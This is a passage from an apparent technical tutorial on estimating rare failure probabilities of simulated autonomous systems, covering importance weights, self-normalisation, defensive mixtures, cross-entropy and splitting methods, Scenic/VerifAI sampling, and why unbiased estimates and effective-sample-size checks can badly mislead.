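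The tester could avoid the factor by logging every attempt, including the rejected ones, and multiplying all their density ratios together. Naderiparizi and colleagues prove that this weight is also correct on average, but its variance can be infinite. This happens if the squared density ratio, averaged over attempts from the proposal with accepted ones counted as zero, is at least 1. With the pass rates above, that average is at least (299/300)²/(99/100), or about 1.003, whatever the programs contain, so the variance is infinite even though the programs are ordinary.

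The factor often cancels. For example, suppose the target is the pedestrian program from the last section without its soft requirement, and the proposal is the same program with `require[0.5] trigger < 12`. No hard requirement involves the trigger distance, and Scenic doesn't redraw its decision about a soft requirement, so both programs have the same Z. Trigger distances below 12 metres make up 10% of the target's scenes and 55% of the proposal's, so their weight is 0.1/0.55, or about 0.18. Longer distances have a weight of 0.9/0.45 = 2.

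The car that hits pedestrians only when they step out less than 12 metres ahead fails in 55% of scenarios sampled from the proposal. Applying the weight corrects this rate to 10%. With the density from the 2019 appendix, the weight would be 0.55 and the estimated failure rate would be 30%.

### Estimated constants and self-normalised weights

When the constants don't cancel, the tester has to estimate them, and dividing by an estimate introduces a bias. Suppose the estimate of Z_t is equally likely to be 10% too low or 10% too high. Its average is correct, but 1/0.9 and 1/1.1 average about 1.01, so the weights are about 1% too large on average. When the tester estimates Z_t as the share of attempts that pass, the relative bias is roughly one over the number that pass. With 10,000 passing attempts, it is about 0.01%, far below the random error of 1%. The resulting estimator is biased but consistent,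 meaning that it converges on p as the numbers of runs and attempts grow.

Naderiparizi and colleagues avoid this bias by estimating 1/Z_t directly. The average number of attempts needed to get one accepted scene is 1/Z_t, so the tester can generate a fixed number of accepted scenes from the target program and average the number of attempts each one took. The share of attempts that pass is already an unbiased estimate of Z_s. If the tester makes the two estimates from separate attempts that aren't used in the test itself, their product is correct on average and the failure rate estimate is unbiased again. The product still has random error, which more test runs don't reduce because it affects every weight equally.

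A more common solution is to divide by the sum of the weights:

p̃ = Σ w(xᵢ)Fᵢ / Σ w(xᵢ)

Statisticians call these self-normalised weights. Any constant that multiplies every weight cancels because it appears in both the numerator and the denominator, so the tester doesn't need to know either Z. As n grows, the average of wF approaches p and the average of w approaches 1, up to the same constant, so the estimator is consistent. However, it is biased. With a single run, the weight cancels and p̃ equals F, so the average of p̃ is r, the failure rate under the proposal, instead of p. In the example with half the samples from hard scenes, r is 1% and p is 2 in 100,000. Hesterberg shows that the bias shrinks in proportion to 1/n.

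Self-normalised weights also make the support condition stricter. Their denominator estimates the total probability of all situations, so the proposal must cover even those where the system can't fail. Suppose the system never fails in ordinary scenes, and the tester draws only hard ones, each with a weight of 0.001. If 2% of the runs fail, the usual estimator multiplies 2% by 0.001 and gets the right answer. With self-normalised weights, the 0.001 cancels and the estimate is 2%, a thousand times too high.

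No proposal can bring the variance to zero when the weights are self-normalised. Owen (2018) notes in his lecture slides, *Monte Carlo*, that the best proposal for such weights puts only half of its samples among the failures. Llorente and Martino derive a bound showing that, even with the best proposal, the relative error for a rare failure is at least about 2/√n after n runs, so an error of 10% takes about 400 runs or more.

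A small experiment by Hesterberg suggests that self-normalising can do much worse in practice. He estimated the 1% probability that a standard normal draw exceeds 2.326, using 40 draws at a time from a normal distribution centred on 2.326. Over 2,000 repetitions, the typical error was 0.26 percentage points with the usual weights and 2.03 with self-normalised ones. Plain Monte Carlo would have had a typical error of 1.57 points, so self-normalising did worse than not using importance sampling at all. This happened because the few draws from the bulk of the standard normal distribution had large weights, which made the denominator erratic, although none of them counted towards the event.

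He recommends the usual weights for small probabilities, though the self-normalised estimate has the advantage of always lying between 0 and 1, while the usual estimate can exceed 1 in a small sample. When two scenario programs have unknown constants, estimating Z_s/Z_t separately is generally worth the extra attempts, which take little computation because they don't involve the simulator.

### What a narrowed range leaves out

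Narrowing a range to its dangerous part is the most natural way to get more failures out of a scenario program, but it breaks the support condition. If the tester changes the trigger distance from `Range(10, 30)` to `Range(10, 12)`, the density rises from 1/20 to 1/2, so every scene has a weight of 0.1. If the car hits every pedestrian who steps out less than 12 metres ahead and 1% of those who step out further away, the true failure rate is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 10.9%. Every run from the narrowed program fails, so the weighted estimate stays at 10% however many runs the tester adds.

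That 10% is the probability that a pedestrian steps out at less than 12 metres and the car hits them, so it is a lower limit on the overall failure rate. Self-normalised weights would give 100%, which is the failure rate within the narrowed scenario. No weighting can show how often the car fails at longer distances, because none were sampled.

Narrowing is legitimate if the tester can show that the system never fails in the excluded scenes, for instance with a proof like the one in ScenicProver's braking test. Without a proof, the tester is guessing about scenes that nobody simulated.

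A range can also shrink by accident when only the proposal program enforces a hard requirement, including one of Scenic's defaults. For example, if the rule that the ego car must be able to see every object is off in the target program but on in the proposal program, the proposal never generates pedestrians outside the car's view, who may well be the ones the car is most likely to hit.

### Mixing the target into the proposal

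A simple safeguard is to draw some of the samples from the target distribution itself. Hesterberg calls the result a defensive mixture. With probability λ the tester draws from the target and otherwise from the proposal, so the density is λt(x) + (1 − λ)s(x). The weight then has an upper limit:

w(x) = t(x) / (λt(x) + (1 − λ)s(x)) ≤ t(x) / (λt(x)) = 1/λ

The mixture can produce every scene that the target can, so the support condition always holds, including for self-normalised weights. The tester has to divide by the mixture's density for every scene, whichever part of the mixture it came from, or the limit no longer applies.

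Limiting the weights also limits the variance. The average of w²F under the mixture equals the average of wF under the target, which is at most p/λ. The variance is therefore at most (p/λ − p²)/n, or about 1/λ times the variance of plain Monte Carlo. In the example with hard and ordinary scenes, drawing half of each is almost the same as mixing equal parts of the target and the hard scenes, so no weight exceeds 2. The proposal with 99% hard scenes has a λ of about 0.01 and weights of up to 100, which explains how it could do 33 times worse than plain Monte Carlo.

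Hesterberg generally uses a λ between 0.1 and 0.5. In his experiment with the normal distribution, mixing in 10% of the target hardly changed the typical error with the usual weights (0.27 percentage points instead of 0.26) and cut it from 2.03 to 0.49 with self-normalised ones. The mixture loses more precision when the proposal is already excellent. With the ideal proposal and a λ of 0.1, about one run in ten would come from the target and almost none of those would fail, so the variance would no longer be zero. The mixture also doesn't make overlooked failures easier to find, because a failure that only the target part can produce turns up λ times as often as in plain Monte Carlo.

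A soft requirement in Scenic creates a defensive mixture. For example, `require[0.9] trigger < 12` enforces the distance limit with probability 0.9 and otherwise samples from the unrestricted program. The unrestricted program's share of the mixture, λ, is therefore 0.1, and no importance weight exceeds 10.

Limited weights also make it possible to calculate an upper bound on the failure rate that holds for a finite sample. The Clopper–Pearson bound doesn't apply to weighted results, because they aren't simple counts. Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, derive a replacement for control systems. With probability at least 1 − β,

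p ≤ p̂ + √( 2V ln(2/β) / n ) + 7 W ln(2/β) / (3(n − 1))

where V is the variance of the weighted results in the sample and W is the largest possible weight. In a simulated cruise-control test, the gap between their bound and the true failure probability shrank roughly in proportion to 1/n, compared with 1/√n for the binomial bound on unweighted runs.

For very rare failures, the last term can be much larger than the others, so a weighted sample can give an accurate estimate with far fewer runs than it needs for a tight bound. In the example where ordinary scenes never fail, 10,000 runs, half of them from hard scenes, give an estimate of about 2 in 100,000 with a relative error of 10%. But the 95% bound is about 1.7 in 1,000, almost all of it from the last term. By the rule of three, 10,000 plain runs without a failure would give a tighter bound of 3 in 10,000.

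For language models, the limit on an answer's weight depends on whether the models are mixed once per answer or at every token, the word or piece of a word produced at each step. Angell and colleagues mix the target model with an unsafe version of it at every token. Each token's ratio is then at most 1/λ, but the answer's weight is the product of these ratios. With λ at 0.5 and an answer of 100 tokens, the limit on the weight is 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰. Choosing one of the two models at random before the first token and letting it write the whole answer would keep the limit at 2.

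## Algorithms that steer sampling towards failures

Importance weights correct for sampling from a proposal distribution, but the tester still has to find a good proposal. In the example with hard and ordinary scenes, the tester knew where to look for failures, but often nobody does. If the failure rate is one in a million, a first batch of 1,000 runs will almost certainly contain no failures to learn from.

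Adaptive algorithms learn from near misses instead. They need a danger score h(x) that rises as a run comes closer to failure, where x stands for all the random choices in the run. For the pedestrian program, the score could be minus the smallest distance in metres between the car and the pedestrian. A pass at 3 metres scores −3, a pass at half a metre −0.5, and a collision 0, so a run fails when h(x) ≥ 0. Some papers score the remaining safety margin, so their thresholds fall instead of rising like the ones below. As before, t and s are the target and proposal densities.

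### The cross-entropy method

The cross-entropy method starts from a family of densities s(x; v), such as normal distributions with an adjustable mean v. The tester must be able to sample from every member of the family and calculate its density. Kinnear and DiazDelaO (2026), in *Niching Importance Sampling for Multi-modal Rare-event Simulation*, give the formulas behind these steps:

1. Choose a starting v that makes the proposal equal or close to the target distribution.
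2. Draw N runs from s(x; v) and score them.
3. Set a threshold L at the score that the most dangerous 10% of runs reach. If more than 10% already fail, set L to the failure threshold.
4. Refit the proposal to those dangerous runs by choosing the v′ that maximises Σ w(xᵢ) · 1{h(xᵢ) ≥ L} · ln s(xᵢ; v′), where w(x) = t(x)/s(x; v).
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until L reaches the failure threshold. Then draw a fresh sample from the final proposal and calculate the usual weighted estimate.

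In the last round, step 4 searches the family for the member closest in Kullback–Leibler divergence to the ideal proposal, which is the target distribution conditioned on failure.

Suppose a drone crashes only in gusts above 4.75, on a scale where gust strength has a standard normal distribution under the target. The crash probability is about one in a million. If the proposal is a normal distribution with standard deviation 1, step 4 sets its new mean to the weighted average of the dangerous draws. Random variation aside, over four rounds the threshold goes from 1.3 to 3.0, 4.6 and 4.75, and the mean moves to 1.8, 3.3, 4.8 and 4.9. With the last of these means, 58% of draws are crashes. Four rounds of 1,000 runs each and a final sample of 1,000 give a relative error of about 7%. Plain Monte Carlo would need about 180 million runs to achieve the same error.

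The method fails when the family contains no good proposal. If the drone also crashed in gusts below −4.75, a single normal distribution would either concentrate on one side or stay in the middle, where crashes are rare. The method also works poorly when x consists of many numbers, because a few runs can then have almost all the weight in step 4, and the refitted proposal depends mostly on those runs.

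### Proposals that react during a run

Both problems get worse when the system acts over time. With six random disturbances at each of 200 time steps, x consists of 1,200 numbers. The most dangerous disturbance also depends on what has happened so far. For a pendulum, it is a push in the direction the pendulum is already leaning.

*Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* uses a neural network that takes the current state z as input and outputs a normal distribution for the next disturbance u. The tester has to supply the target density of u in each state and a way to score how dangerous a whole run is.

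1. Train the network to imitate the target density of the disturbances, and simulate N runs with it. These form the current set.
2. Simulate N new runs with the network's disturbances. Record whether each one fails and its weight, w = ∏ t(uₖ | zₖ) / s(uₖ | zₖ), with one factor for each time step k.
3. Give every run the value v = w / (1 + e^(−h/β)), where β is a small constant. Replace each run in the current set by a new one with probability min(1, v_new / v_old).
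4. Adjust the network to make the disturbances in the current set more probable.
5. After a fixed number of rounds of steps 2 to 4, calculate the usual weighted estimate from all recorded runs.

The fraction in step 3 is a smooth version of the failure indicator. If step 3 used the indicator itself, every safe run would have the value zero, so almost no new run could enter the set. The smoothing affects only the search, because step 5 counts real failures. The estimate stays unbiased even though the proposal keeps changing, as long as each run's weight is calculated from the density that the run was sampled from.

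The method was tested on four simulated systems, with ten trials of 50,000 runs each. One was a pendulum that a controller is meant to keep within 45° of upright, with a failure rate of about 2 in 100,000. The cross-entropy method, which used the same proposal in every state, pushed the pendulum in only one direction, and its estimates were 54% too low on average. The estimates from state-dependent proposals were 4% too low. That gap may be noise, because the reference value came from 10 million plain runs with only about 196 failures and so has an error of 7%. On an F-16 ground-avoidance system, the state-dependent method had an average absolute error of 9%, compared with 113% for the cross-entropy method.

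Long runs remain difficult because a ratio of only 1.05 at each of 200 steps multiplies to a weight of about 17,000. A normal distribution also has only one peak, so it can't favour hard pushes in both directions when the pendulum is exactly upright.

### Splitting runs that come close to failure

Multilevel splitting leaves the probabilities in the simulator alone and copies the runs that get into danger. It divides the way to failure into levels with rising thresholds L₁ < L₂ < … < L_K, the last of which is failure itself. The failure rate is then a product of conditional probabilities:

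p = P(reach L₁) × P(reach L₂ | reached L₁) × … × P(reach L_K | reached L_K−1)

Each factor can be large enough to estimate by counting. López and Azarbahram describe the simplest version, with thresholds that the tester fixes in advance:

1. Start M runs from the target distribution.
2. Continue each run until its score reaches the next threshold or the run ends. Count the number S that reach it, and save the full state of the simulation at that moment.
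3. Record S/M as the estimate of this level's factor. If S is 0, stop and report a failure rate of 0.
4. Copy the saved states until there are M again, and continue each copy with fresh random numbers.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 up to the last threshold, and multiply the factors.

For step 4, *Rare Collision Risk Estimation of Autonomous Vehicles with Multi-Agent Situation Awareness* (Zaker, Blom and colleagues, 2024) copies every survivor the same number of times, then fills the remaining places by giving randomly chosen survivors one extra copy. If 96 of 1,000 runs survive, each gets ten places in the next population and 40 of them get an eleventh.

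Suppose a run must pass six levels to fail and has a 0.1 chance of passing each one. The failure rate is then 0.1⁶, or one in a million. With 1,000 runs per level, about 100 pass each time, so no level's probability is estimated from only a handful of events. López and Azarbahram approximate the squared relative error as the sum of (1 − pₖ)/(pₖM) over the levels, where pₖ is the probability of passing level k and M is the number of runs per level. Here the sum is 6 × 9/1,000 = 0.054, so 6,000 partial runs give a relative error of 23%. An error of 10% takes 5,400 runs per level, or 32,400 in all, compared with 100 million for plain Monte Carlo.

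The same formula shows how the number of levels matters for a rate of one in a million and an error of 10%:

| Levels | Chance of passing each | Partial runs needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (plain Monte Carlo) | 0.000001 | 100 million |
| 2 | 0.001 | 400,000 |
| 3 | 0.01 | 89,000 |
| 6 | 0.1 | 32,000 |
| 20 | 0.5 | 40,000 |
| 60 | 0.79 | 93,000 |

These figures are optimistic because the formula doesn't account for the history that copies share. If all the survivors at level 5 descend from three runs at level 1, they provide less information than the same number of independent runs would.

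Splitting doesn't need the density of the scenario program, because the tester draws scenes from the target program and never calculates f or Z. However, the simulator must be able to stop, save its state and continue with new random numbers. For a Scenic program, the saved state must include the positions of the cars, the progress of every behaviour and the memory of the driving system.

Splitting also needs some randomness to remain after a run is copied, so that the copies can differ. In the example of the car that hits every pedestrian who steps out less than 12 metres ahead and nobody else, Scenic draws the trigger distance with the scene, which fixes the outcome before the simulation starts. All copies of a run would end the same way, and splitting would do no better than plain Monte Carlo.

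### Subset simulation

Subset simulation uses the same product but changes the random choices themselves, so it also works when the scene settles the outcome. Helal and Elvira (2025), in *Efficient rare event estimation for multimodal and high-dimensional system reliability*, describe how it sets each threshold at a quantile of the scores. A typical version has these steps:

1. Draw N situations from the target distribution, run the system in each and score the results.
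2. Set the threshold L at the score that the most dangerous 10% reach, and record a factor of 0.1.
3. Start a Markov chain from each of these situations. At every step of the chain, propose a small change from x to x′ and accept it with probability min(1, t(x′)/t(x)). Then run the system, and go back to x if the new score is below L.
4. When the chains have produced N situations, return to step 2. Once at least 10% of them fail, record the share that fail as the last factor and multiply all the factors.

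This method needs only ratios of the target density, so the unknown constant Z of a Scenic program cancels. It rejects any change that breaks a hard requirement.

Successive situations in a chain resemble each other, so 1,000 of them provide less information than 1,000 independent ones. A chain may also be unable to move from one group of failures to another if the situations between them are safe. According to *From Research to Practice* (2026), a review of how companies test driving systems, practitioners already use similar techniques but see the large number of scenario parameters as a key limitation.

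### When the product is unbiased

With fixed thresholds, the splitting estimate is exactly unbiased, even though the factors for different levels depend on each other. If S of M runs survive a level, each survivor gets M/S copies on average, and each copy carries S/M of that survivor's probability. Copying therefore leaves the total probability of every possible future unchanged on average. Tests in which all the runs die out must be counted as zeros, because a tester who discards them and starts again will overestimate the failure rate on average.

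*Unbiased simulation of rare events in continuous time* (2021) warns that existing implementations generally give biased estimates when the process runs in continuous time, because a program that advances in steps can't catch the exact moment a score crosses a threshold. If the simulator is defined in steps, the estimate is still unbiased for the simulated system.

Good thresholds are hard to choose in advance, so adaptive multilevel splitting chooses them as it runs. It scores each of n runs by the highest value it reached, discards the k lowest runs and sets the threshold at the highest discarded score. It then replaces the discarded runs with copies of surviving runs, continues each copy from the moment the original first exceeded the threshold, and multiplies the estimate by 1 − k/n. *Unbiasedness of some generalized Adaptive Multilevel Splitting algorithms* (2015) proves that this estimate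 is unbiased too if the splitting is implemented properly. For example, if several runs tie at the threshold, the algorithm must discard all of them and replace k in the factor with the total number of runs discarded.

*Analysis of Adaptive Multilevel Splitting algorithms in an idealized case* (Bréhier, Lelièvre and Rousset, 2014) proves the same result for any k when the replacements are independent draws from above the threshold. The estimate is unbiased if the threshold is set at the highest discarded score. If it is set at the lowest surviving score instead, and 100 of 1,000 runs survive each level, the estimate is about 1% too high for each level, or 5% after five levels.

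Draws from a Markov chain are not independent, but the estimate is still unbiased if the thresholds are fixed and each step of the chain preserves the target distribution above the threshold. This holds even when the chains hardly move. Subset simulation usually chooses its thresholds from the same runs it uses for the estimate, so the proofs of unbiasedness don't apply. The estimate then generally has a small bias, which shrinks as the number of runs per level grows.

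### What the score has to do

All these methods depend on a score that rises on the way to failure. López and Azarbahram point out that it needn't rise steadily in every run, as long as states closer to failure score higher on average. Splitting also requires every failure to score at least as high as the last threshold, a condition stated in *Adaptive Multilevel Splitting* (2025), a study of financial derivatives. Failures with lower scores would be missing from the estimate. If the condition holds, a poorly chosen score makes estimates from splitting with fixed thresholds less precise but doesn't bias them.

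The loss of precision can be severe. Dengler, Budde and Carnevali (2026), in *A Taxonomy of Distance Metrics for Time-Sensitive Importance Splitting*, say that the efficiency of splitting depends mainly on the choice of score. One of their examples is a power system that fails only if the backup supply breaks down before the mains does. How close it is to failure depends on how long each part will keep working. A score that counts only broken parts gives the same value to states close to failure and states far from it.

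A score that records only whether a run failed can't guide these algorithms until the first failure turns up. Every run before then scores 0, so there is no most dangerous 10% to refit to and no intermediate level at which to split. Viswanadha, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Parallel and Multi-Objective Falsification with Scenic and VerifAI*, ran into this problem when they simulated a car that had to keep 5 metres away from each of five others. When only a violation of all five distances counted as unsafe, the cross-entropy method found no failures. A different search method, which gave credit for each distance violated, found runs that violated all five.

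A score can also rise in the wrong direction. Kinnear and DiazDelaO use a test function in which two inputs, a and b, both have standard normal distributions, and the system fails if a reaches 4 or b reaches 5. As b grows, the safety margin shrinks quickly at first and then very slowly. As a grows, the margin hardly changes until a reaches 3.5 and then collapses. The normal distribution gives these probabilities of getting to a given margin:

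| Safety margin left | Through a, per million | Through b, per million |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 108 | 22,750 |
| 0.2 | 72 | 1,350 |
| 0.1 | 48 | 32 |
| 0 (failure) | 32 | 0.3 |

At a margin of 0.3, about 99.5% of the dangerous runs have a large b, so an algorithm that follows them shifts its sampling towards large values of b. But b causes less than 1% of the failures.

### A benchmark from 2026

Kinnear and DiazDelaO compared three adaptive methods on this function and four other problems, running each method 100 times per problem. The first two were an improved cross-entropy method and sequential importance sampling, a relative of subset simulation. Both replace the hard thresholds with a smooth function that gradually sharpens. The third was their own niching method, which first looks for separate groups of failures. It tests the situation halfway between two dangerous ones, and if the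 midpoint is safer than both, it assigns the two to different groups. It then fits a proposal with several components and calculates a weighted estimate.

The table gives average estimates per million for three of the problems, with the standard deviation across the 100 repetitions as a percentage of the average. The reference rates come from 10 million or 100 million plain runs.

| Problem | Inputs | Reference rate | Sequential | Cross-entropy | Niching |
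|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading function | 2 | 31.8 | 41.6 (280%) | 29.2 (35%) | 30.5 (7%) |
| Misleading function | 100 | 31.8 | 29.5 (231%) | 0.27 (24%) | 30.6 (10%) |
| Car suspension | 3 | 1.32 | 0 | 1.32 (25%) | 1.42 (4%) |
| Car suspension | 99 | 1.32 | 0 | 0.01 (382%) | 1.28 (10%) |
| Loan portfolio | 252 | 11.2 | 10.6 (145%) | 10.8 (9%) | 10.3 (8%) |

With 100 inputs, the cross-entropy estimate for the misleading function was more than a hundred times too low. It almost matched the 0.29 per million that b contributes, so the method evidently missed the failures through a. Sequential importance sampling was about right on average, but its individual estimates varied so much that a single one would be of little use. On the suspension problem with 3 inputs, it found no failures in 100 repetitions of about 16,500 simulations each.

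The niching method was accurate throughout, but Kinnear and DiazDelaO chose most of the problems because they mislead the other methods. On the loan portfolio, which has only one important group of failures, the cross-entropy method did equally well with fewer simulations (23,300 versus 35,600). The niching method's search was also limited to about ten starting failures, so it would probably underestimate the failure rate of a system with many more important groups. Kinnear and DiazDelaO note that plain Monte Carlo may take less computation when there are very many groups.

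### Weighting the samples from VerifAI

VerifAI, the search tool that works with Scenic, uses some of the same algorithms to find failures but does not estimate how often they occur. *VERIFAI* (Dreossi, Fremont and colleagues, 2019) describes a loop in which a sampler chooses the parameters, a simulator runs the scenario, and a monitor scores the result and passes the score back to the sampler. In one test, the search revealed that a neural network failed to detect traffic cones when the car behind them was orange.

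Whether a tester can turn such a search into an estimate depends on the sampler. VerifAI's cross-entropy sampler divides each parameter's range into equal intervals and learns a probability of choosing each interval. If the target distribution is uniform over B intervals and the sampler chooses interval j with probability πⱼ, a draw from that interval has a weight of (1/B)/πⱼ. With five intervals, a draw from an interval that the sampler chooses 60% of the time has a weight of 0.2/0.6, or one third. The tester has to record πⱼ at the time of each draw and make sure that no interval's probability falls to zero.

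The multi-armed bandit sampler that Viswanadha and colleagues added doesn't allow this. It calculates a value for each interval from the failures found there and a bonus for intervals it has rarely tried, then picks the interval with the highest value. Unless there is a tie, every other interval has zero probability of being picked at that step, so the support condition fails. Viswanadha and colleagues calculated confidence intervals only for the Halton sampler, whose evenly spread points they treated as an approximation of random sampling.

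Scenic's requirements add another complication because Scenic calls the external sampler inside its rejection loop. If a requirement depends on the sampler's parameters, the constant Z changes whenever the sampler updates. When the sampler updates after every run, each run has its own Z, and the tester has only one accepted scene to estimate it from.

Separating the search from the estimate is simpler. To produce training data, *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (2020) used the cross-entropy sampler to turn a general Scenic program into one that concentrates on failures. A tester could freeze such a program, mix in some scenes from the target program and draw a new sample of a size fixed in advance, but would also have to give each external parameter a target density. The weights between two scenario programs then apply as before.

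## How an unbiased estimator can give a badly wrong estimate

An unbiased estimate is right on average over many repetitions of the test, but most testers run it only once. A single run can have a 98% chance of giving an estimate that is a tenth of the true failure rate, with only a small estimated error.

### A test that misses most of the failures

In the earlier example, one scene in 1,000 is hard and the system fails in 2% of hard scenes. Suppose that it also fails in 1.8 of every 10,000 ordinary scenes. The true failure rate is

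0.001 × 0.02 + 0.999 × 0.00018 ≈ 0.0002

or 2 in 10,000, and nine out of ten failures happen in ordinary scenes. The tester suspects only the hard ones and takes 99% of 10,000 draws from them. Each hard scene then has a weight of 0.001/0.99, or about 0.001, and each ordinary scene a weight of 0.999/0.01 = 99.9.

The 9,900 hard scenes produce about 198 failures, which contribute 2 in 100,000 to the estimate. The 100 ordinary scenes produce 0.018 failures on average. About 98% of tests therefore see no ordinary failure and report a rate of 2 in 100,000, with a stated relative error of 7%. In the other 2%, a single ordinary failure adds 99.9/10,000 and the estimate jumps to about 1 in 100, fifty times the true rate. The average is still right:

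0.982 × 0.00002 + 0.018 × 0.01 ≈ 0.0002

The true relative error of this test is about 670%, compared with 71% for plain Monte Carlo with the same number of runs. Repeating the test doesn't help much, because ten repetitions have an 83% chance of all giving the same low estimate.

By Markov's inequality, an unbiased estimate that can't be negative has at most a 1/k chance of being at least k times the true value, but no similar limit applies to its chance of being far too low.

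The same thing happens with smooth distributions. Suppose the drone from the last section crashes in gusts above 4.75 or below −4.3, and the proposal is a normal distribution centred on 4.75. Fewer than one draw in a billion billion falls below −4.3, so the estimate settles at 1 in a million when the true rate is 9.6 in a million. Arief, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation*, prove a general version of this and warn that the error estimated from the sample can look reasonable throughout. In their experiment with two separate groups of failures, the cross-entropy method with a single normal distribution found only one group and gave estimates about 50% too low, usually with a stated error below 5%. Adaptive multilevel splitting gave estimates 30% to 40% too low. A proposal with two normal components did well.

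### Why the usual checks miss it

A common check is the effective sample size, the number of equally weighted samples that a weighted sample is roughly worth:

(Σwᵢ)² / Σwᵢ²

In the usual outcome of the example, all 198 failures have the same weight, so their effective sample size is 198, the highest possible value. If an ordinary failure turns up, the effective sample size falls to about 1. Someone relying on this check would therefore accept the misleading tests and reject the few that include the kind of failure the others missed.

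The effective sample size is about 100 if it is calculated over all 10,000 runs instead. This low value doesn't show that the estimate is wrong, because it would be the same if ordinary scenes never failed and the estimate really were accurate to 7%. The tester could raise it to 10,000 by drawing only hard scenes, but would then never see an ordinary scene fail. The average weight would reveal that mistake, since it would be 0.001 instead of 1. When 1% of the scenes drawn are ordinary, however, the average weight is close to 1 and doesn't reveal the problem.

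Yang and colleagues use the effective sample size to tune their proposals, but caution that the weights in a sample can't be used to confirm coverage of failures missing from that sample. They also explain why squared error can mislead when researchers compare methods on problems with known answers. An estimate that is too low adds at most 1 to the squared relative error, while one that is 100 times too high adds 9,801. If twenty repetitions of the example produced no ordinary failure, the error would appear to be 90%, when it is actually 670%. Yang and colleagues instead measure how many orders of magnitude separate the estimate from the truth in 95% of repeated tests, which is one in the example.

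The estimated variance can be misleadingly small for the same reason. Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, prove that for any tolerance there is a sample size at which the estimated variance will probably fall below that tolerance, however poor the proposal distribution. Their upper bound on that sample size is astronomically large, so the theorem matters mainly in principle, but they also give a practical example. They used batches of 100 tosses of a fair coin to estimate a quantity for a coin that lands heads 70% of the time. The estimated standard deviation stayed fairly small up to a million batches, even at sample sizes where the actual error was large.

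Chatterjee and Diaconis suggest averaging the largest weight's share of the total over repeated samples, and accepting the estimate only if this average is below a threshold such as 1%. They point out that this check can fail too, if a rarely sampled situation has a very large weight. For the 198 failures in the example, the share is about 0.5%, so the estimate passes.

### How many runs are enough

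Chatterjee and Diaconis also derive the sample size that importance sampling needs. For a rare failure, it depends on how far the proposal s is from the ideal proposal s*, which is the target distribution conditioned on failure:

n ≈ e^L, where L = ∫ s*(x) ln( s*(x)/s(x) ) dx

L is the Kullback–Leibler divergence that the cross-entropy method is designed to minimise. The ratio s*(x)/s(x) is the weight of a failure divided by the failure rate, w(x)/p. Under plain Monte Carlo every weight is 1, so L = ln(1/p) and the formula gives the expected n ≈ 1/p. With far fewer than e^L runs, the estimate will most likely be too low.

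"Far fewer" here depends on how much ln(w/p) varies from failure to failure. In the example, w/p is about 5 for failures in hard scenes and 500,000 for those in ordinary scenes. The formula gives about 160,000 runs, which is too few to expect even one failure in an ordinary scene. *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling* (Beh, Flayac and colleagues, 2026) replaces the average with an exact condition. The estimate converges on the true rate if and only if w/p becomes negligible compared with n for a failure drawn at random from those that occur under the target. For nine out of ten such failures in the example, w/p is 50 times n. The paper also proves that seeing many failures is necessary but not sufficient, as the 198 failures in the example illustrate.

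Block and Shetty (2026), in *Partition Function Estimation under Bounded f-Divergence*, give the sample size for a chosen accuracy. They define coverage at M as the probability, under the distribution of interest, of situations where its density is at least M times that of the proposal. Here that distribution is s*, so coverage at M is the share of failures with w/p of at least M. For a relative error ε, the tester finds an M large enough that

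(1/M) ∫₀^M (coverage at m) dm ≤ ε

and needs about M/ε runs, up to a constant factor. In the example, an error of 10% requires an M of 4.5 million and about 45 million runs. Plain Monte Carlo would need 500,000. With a suitable estimator, the result holds even when the weights have infinite variance.

A tester can't use any of these formulas to decide when to stop, because they all require knowing where the failures are and how probable they are. Chatterjee and Diaconis acknowledge this limitation in their own result.

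### Why long runs are harder

When the proposal changes the random choices at every step, the weight of a run is a product of one ratio per step. Suppose the logarithm of each ratio varies independently with a standard deviation of 0.1. Over 1,000 steps the variances add up to 10, so the log weight is roughly normal with a standard deviation of about 3.2. Since the weights must average 1, the log weight is centred on −5, and a typical weight is e⁻⁵, or about 0.007. The mean squared weight is e¹⁰, or about 22,000, so a million runs are equivalent to about 45 equally weighted ones. Doubling the number of steps would raise the mean squared weight to e²⁰, almost 500 million.

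Half of the total weight comes from about one run in 1,300. A test of 100 runs has a 92% chance of containing none of these runs, so it will usually underestimate the rate of any failure whose occurrence is unrelated to the weight. Chatterjee and Diaconis's formula for the required sample size gives e⁵, or about 150 runs, but adding one standard deviation of the log weight to the exponent raises this to 3,500, and adding two raises it to about 80,000.

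The tester can avoid this by changing only how the starting scene is sampled, but failures caused by later events then stay as rare as before.

### What the remedies cost

Mixing in more of the target distribution caps the weights and makes overlooked failures more likely to turn up. The table shows what a test with capped weights can guarantee with 10,000 draws in the example, using Dietrich and colleagues' bound from the section on importance weights. The last row instead uses the rule of three and assumes that no failures occurred in the test.

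| Share of ordinary scenes | Chance of seeing no ordinary failure | 95% upper bound after such a test |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 98% | 8.6% |
| 10% | 84% | 0.86% |
| 50% | 41% | 0.17% |
| 99.9% (plain Monte Carlo) | 17% | 0.03% |

In the first row, the tester would report a failure rate of 0.002% with an error of 7%, but the data rule out only rates above 8.6%. Adding ordinary scenes tightens this bound but produces fewer failures in hard scenes, so the estimate for those scenes becomes less precise.

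Another remedy is to repeat the test with a different proposal. If two estimates differ by much more than their stated errors, at least one is wrong, probably the lower one, because an unbiased estimate is rarely many times too high. Arief, Huang and colleagues applied this reasoning to a car-following simulation in which plain Monte Carlo produced no crashes. A proposal with 64 normal components gave higher estimates than a single normal distribution or splitting, so they concluded that the estimates from the other two methods were too low. Agreement is weaker evidence that the estimates are right, since two proposals built from the same early failures can miss the same scenes.

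The most direct check is plain Monte Carlo. At the example's estimated rate of 2 in 100,000, the tester would expect one failure in 50,000 plain runs but would see about ten. This check takes five times as many runs as the original test, and a failure rate of one in a billion would require far too many runs. In that case, the tester can compare the two methods on a milder, more frequent event, such as a near miss, although near misses may have different causes from failures. In Kinnear and DiazDelaO's misleading function, the input that caused 99.5% of near misses caused less than 1% of failures.

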